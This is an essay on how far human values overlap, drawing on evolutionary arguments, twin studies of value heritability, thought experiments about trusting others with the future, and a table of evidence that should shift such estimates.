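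Yudkowsky (2008) argues in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* that complex adaptations have to evolve one gene at a time, with each gene becoming nearly universal before another that depends on it can spread. If an adaptation needs six genes and each is present in 10 per cent of the population, only one individual in a million will have all six, so the genes will bring almost no advantage and natural selection will not spread them. If each gene were present in 99 per cent of the population, 94 per cent of individuals would have all six. Individuals of a species may differ in small ways, such as how smooth a bird's feathers are, but they share complex adaptations such as wings.

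Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to the brain. He notes that people in every known culture seem to feel joy, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise. He allows one exception, that men and women may differ emotionally where natural selection has pushed the sexes in opposite directions.

Several commenters thought the essay left too little room for variation. A gene that depends on a second gene can start to spread when only 20 per cent of the population has the second gene, provided it does no harm in everyone else. Natural selection can also preserve several types if each does best when it is rare. For example, a few cheats can prosper among trusting people, but they do badly once cheats are common. One commenter suspected that some personality differences persist this way.

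Small genetic changes can also have large effects without creating new mechanisms. Dog breeders have produced animals with very different temperaments, although all dogs have the same basic brain. A shared design therefore doesn't rule out large differences in behaviour. But dogs are a poor guide to how much people vary, because selection by breeders is far harsher than natural selection usually is.

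People with the same emotions and instincts can still want conflicting things, just as two identical thermostats in one room will work against each other if one is set to 16 degrees and the other to 24. Two people may both have the emotions that make us value safety and adventure but weigh the two in opposite ways. Sometimes a shared instinct causes the conflict, as when parents who each favour their own child compete for one scholarship.

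The argument from biology is therefore good evidence that people can care about the same things, but much weaker evidence that they weigh those things similarly. Another commenter observed that what all humans have in common cannot settle a moral dispute between two of them, because both sides already have it. The argument also leaves out much of what shapes values, since ideas and customs can change faster than genes spread.

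### What twins show about the settings

Researchers compare identical and fraternal twins to find out how far genetic differences account for differences in values. Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary among people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings, any extra similarity between identical twins should come from their genes. Heritability, the share of the variance among people that genetic differences account for, is then roughly:

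heritability ≈ 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

*Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations* (Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath, 2016) reports on a study of 399 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11, along with their parents. The children rated how much they resembled the people in 30 short descriptions covering eight of Schwartz's values.

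| Value | Correlation, identical twins | Correlation, same-sex fraternal twins | Heritability | Heritability corrected for measurement error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 0.49 | 0.04 | 47% | 62% |
| Benevolence | 0.50 | 0.17 | 40% | 55% |
| Self-direction | 0.38 | 0.19 | 39% | 62% |
| Conformity | 0.40 | 0.22 | 27% | 37% |
| Stimulation | 0.26 | 0.21 | 23% | 33% |
| Power | 0.41 | 0.18 | 21% | 29% |
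| Hedonism | 0.25 | 0.20 | 12% | 16% |
| Security | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0% | 0% |

For self-direction, the simple formula gives 2 × (0.38 − 0.19), or 38 per cent, close to the published 39. For power, it gives 46 per cent, compared with the published 21, because the researchers' model also used data from parents and from twins of opposite sexes. Heritability averaged 26 per cent across the eight values, or 37 per cent after correction. What parents passed on through upbringing accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variance.

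Most of the remaining variance came from influences that twins in the same home do not share, such as different friends. *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations to be morally principled*, a study of Norwegian twins, notes that this category also includes measurement error. Even after Kandler and colleagues corrected for error, unshared influences accounted for half of the variance on average, so identical twins' true scores would correlate at only about 0.5. If the scores follow a bell-shaped curve, identical twins who grow up together differ, on average, about 71 per cent as much as two unrelated children.

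*Beyond culture and the family* (2020), a review of all published twin studies of values, reports statistically significant heritabilities ranging from 24.5 to 85.7 per cent. The range leaves out estimates too small to reach significance, so it makes values look more heritable than the full set of results would.

Genes also influence people's views on some of the questions that divide moral philosophers. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking*, describes research by Timothy Bates on 439 identical and 627 fraternal twins in Australia. Heritability was 58 per cent for the view that everyone's welfare counts equally and 42 per cent for willingness to harm some people for the greater good. The genetic influences on the two attitudes were largely independent, so someone inclined towards one need not be inclined towards the other.

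The answer also depends on the questionnaire. University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Study shakes foundation of morals' role in political ideology* describes a study of twins' "moral foundations", which are basic concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty. The researchers found little sign that these were heritable, or even stable over 18 months. But *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?* (2020) found consistent heritability when participants judged moral dilemmas. Zakharin and Bates (2022) studied two further sets of twins and found that broad groups of moral foundations were heritable.

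Genes can also affect many values at once. *The genetics of neuroticism and human values* (Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues, 2016) scored people on genetic variants associated with neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and low mood. The association between this score and people's values followed a smooth wave around Schwartz's circle. We would expect this pattern if people share the same structure of values and a genetic difference shifts their priorities within it.

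All such figures depend on assumptions about families. Parents pass on customs as well as genes, and *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* explains that the two can produce identical patterns of resemblance. To separate the two influences, researchers need data on adopted children or others who grew up apart from their relatives. Parents' influence may also differ between attitudes. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, a study of twins and their families, found that parents' influence helped to explain why relatives were alike in authoritarianism, but found hardly any such influence on support for some groups dominating others.

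Heritability is the share of the differences among people that genes account for, however large or small those differences are, so it does not measure overlap. If everyone rated kindness between 5.0 and 5.1 on a six-point scale, genes could account for all of the variation and people would still agree almost perfectly. In Kandler and colleagues' twin study, both children and parents rated power far below every other value, but this agreement has no effect on the heritability figures.

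Heritability also doesn't show that a difference would survive reflection, because heritable traits can be corrected, as glasses correct short sight. Still, identical twins raised in the same home already have noticeably different priorities as children, which is a reason to doubt that people would agree if only they had the same upbringing. Nobody has tested whether those differences would shrink if the twins reflected on them as adults.

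### Whom would you trust with the future?

Some people try to judge overlap by asking how happy they would be for someone else, such as a random stranger, a political opponent or a tyrant from the past, to decide humanity's future after a very long period of reflection. If you would be nearly as happy with the stranger as with yourself, you presumably expect the stranger to end up wanting much the same things.

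A gamble can turn the answer into a number. Suppose Ruth can either let the stranger decide or enter a lottery. If she wins, she decides herself, after reflecting for as long as the stranger would. If she loses, the universe will be empty, which she counts as zero. If her own choice is worth 1 to her, the lottery is worth her chance of winning. If she is indifferent between letting the stranger decide and a 70 per cent chance of deciding herself, she is estimating that the stranger's future would be worth 70 per cent as much to her as the one she would choose.

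Comparing Ruth's answers about different candidates can reveal more than a single answer. If she strongly prefers the stranger to her opponent before they reflect, but has no preference between them afterwards, she must think her opponent's views rest largely on mistakes. If she still ranks the tyrant far below the stranger, she may think that the values people start with affect the values they end up with, or she may not believe that the tyrant would reflect.

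That doubt is hard to set aside, because Ruth has to imagine that the tyrant reflects honestly and that power does not corrupt him, and what she knows about tyrants suggests otherwise. Her answer may therefore reflect her judgement of his character or of absolute power instead of his considered values. Unfamiliarity can also distort her view of the stranger. Americans think other people care much more about power than those people say they do, so Ruth may expect less from a stranger than from a friend with the same values.

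Other distortions make overlap look larger. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a collection of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnett writes that he strongly disagrees with many people's values but respects their autonomy and would not deny them their rights. He is also happy for children to have some control over the future even if they don't share his exact values. Someone with this attitude might readily share power with people whose aims he dislikes. Ruth might also expect a stranger who gained power by luck to share it out of fairness, but she would be counting on a compromise, which can work even when values differ.

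To help separate fear of other people from fear of reflection, Ruth could also ask whether she would give the future to herself as she would be after a million years of thought. If that worries her as much as giving it to the stranger does, much of her reluctance has nothing to do with differences between people.

Some people who would trust a reflective stranger say they care less about a person's present opinions than about whether that person would work hard to find out what is right. They also tend to find people who have thought longer about a question persuasive, and they take this as a sign that careful thinkers are converging on the same conclusions. Others reply that people who already share a culture and a way of arguing would find each other's careful thinkers persuasive even if nobody outside their circle would agree.

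Neither side can settle the matter by appealing to moral realism. People might converge because of their common biology even if there are no independent moral truths, and they might discover such truths and not care about them. Moorhouse and MacAskill report that a surprising number of their readers thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what is valuable and bringing it about. This shows how common that view is among people who read long essays on ethics, who may be more inclined to reflect than most people.

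### Figures that answer other questions

MacAskill estimates that the future's expected value, if humanity survives, is 5 to 10 per cent. This figure does not measure how much people's values overlap. Suppose everyone's considered values were identical, but people had only a 7 per cent chance of ever acting on them, and the future would otherwise be worthless. The future's expected value would then be 7 per cent, even though people's values overlapped completely.

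Moorhouse and MacAskill give several reasons why people who agreed might still fail. Competition could produce a future nobody chose, false beliefs could spread because they are catchy, or early decisions could close off the best options before people had worked out what they wanted. People with very different values could also each do well through trade, so success would not show that their values overlap.

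Writers on AI have also estimated how much worse the future would be if AI systems controlled it instead of people. Such an estimate compares two futures and gives little evidence of how much people's values overlap. Suppose someone thinks a future run by AI would be worth a fifth as much as one run by people. They might think the human future would achieve 90 per cent of what they would have chosen themselves and the AI future 18 per cent, or they might put the figures at 10 and 2 per cent.

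Even a direct estimate of how much someone would value a future run by other people may not measure how much their values overlap. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks it plausible that 90 per cent of people would compete for status through things that need little computing power, such as land on Earth or the best-looking stars. The other 10 per cent, who want vast amounts of computing power, could then buy most of it cheaply.

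Suppose this tenth ended up with 99 per cent of all resources. Suppose also that a quarter of its members, holding a quarter of its resources, shared your aims, and nobody else did. Only one person in 40 would agree with you, but about 25 per cent of all resources would go where you wanted. If the rest of the tenth shared your aims too, 99 per cent of resources would. An estimate of this kind therefore depends heavily on what a small group of people want.

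### Evidence that should change an estimate

An observation supports a high estimate only if it would be more likely with high overlap than with low overlap. Suppose you think it equally likely that a typical person would keep 80 per cent or 20 per cent of what they want if someone else decided. You then learn that two people both want to cure malaria. If such agreement had a 99 per cent chance under the high estimate and a 95 per cent chance under the low one, the probability of the high estimate should rise only from 50 to 51 per cent (0.99/1.94).

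Suppose two people from societies with little contact reflect separately and then choose the same one of ten unfamiliar futures. If this had a 60 per cent chance under the high estimate of shared value and a 20 per cent chance under the low one, and the two estimates started out equally likely, the probability of the high estimate should rise from 50 to 75 per cent (0.6/0.8). These numbers are invented, but agreement about unfamiliar choices is stronger evidence than agreement about obvious ones, because people would probably agree about obvious choices under either estimate.

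The table applies the same reasoning to an estimate of how much value one person would keep if another person chose among a wide range of futures based on their own considered values.

| Possible observation | Effect on the estimate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People from very different societies reflect separately and move towards the same weights | Large increase | Neither group pressure nor a shared culture could easily explain it |
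| Two sides of a moral dispute would choose alike whichever set of facts turned out to be true | Increase | Their disagreement came from beliefs, not values |
| People want less for their own families and groups after reflecting | Increase | They have fewer aims that conflict with other people's |
| People in the same room move closer after a weekend's discussion | Small increase | They may have learned the same facts or wanted to seem reasonable |
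| Two countries share 90 per cent of their answers on a typical survey question | Almost none | The answers are unreflective, and similar groups can contain people who disagree |
| Most people say they would let a reflective stranger decide | Almost none | They may be expressing trust or respect for autonomy |
| A value proves more heritable than researchers thought | Small decrease, if any | Inborn differences may be harder to argue away, but they may also be small |
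| The same person reaches very different values when the arguments come in a different order | Decrease, and a wider range | Nothing seems to draw even one person's reflections to a single place |
| Identical twins remain as far apart after years of informed reflection as before | Decrease | Shared genes, upbringing and information were not enough to produce agreement |
| People who agree about today's policies choose very different futures once poverty and disease are gone | Large decrease | They had agreed mainly about means |
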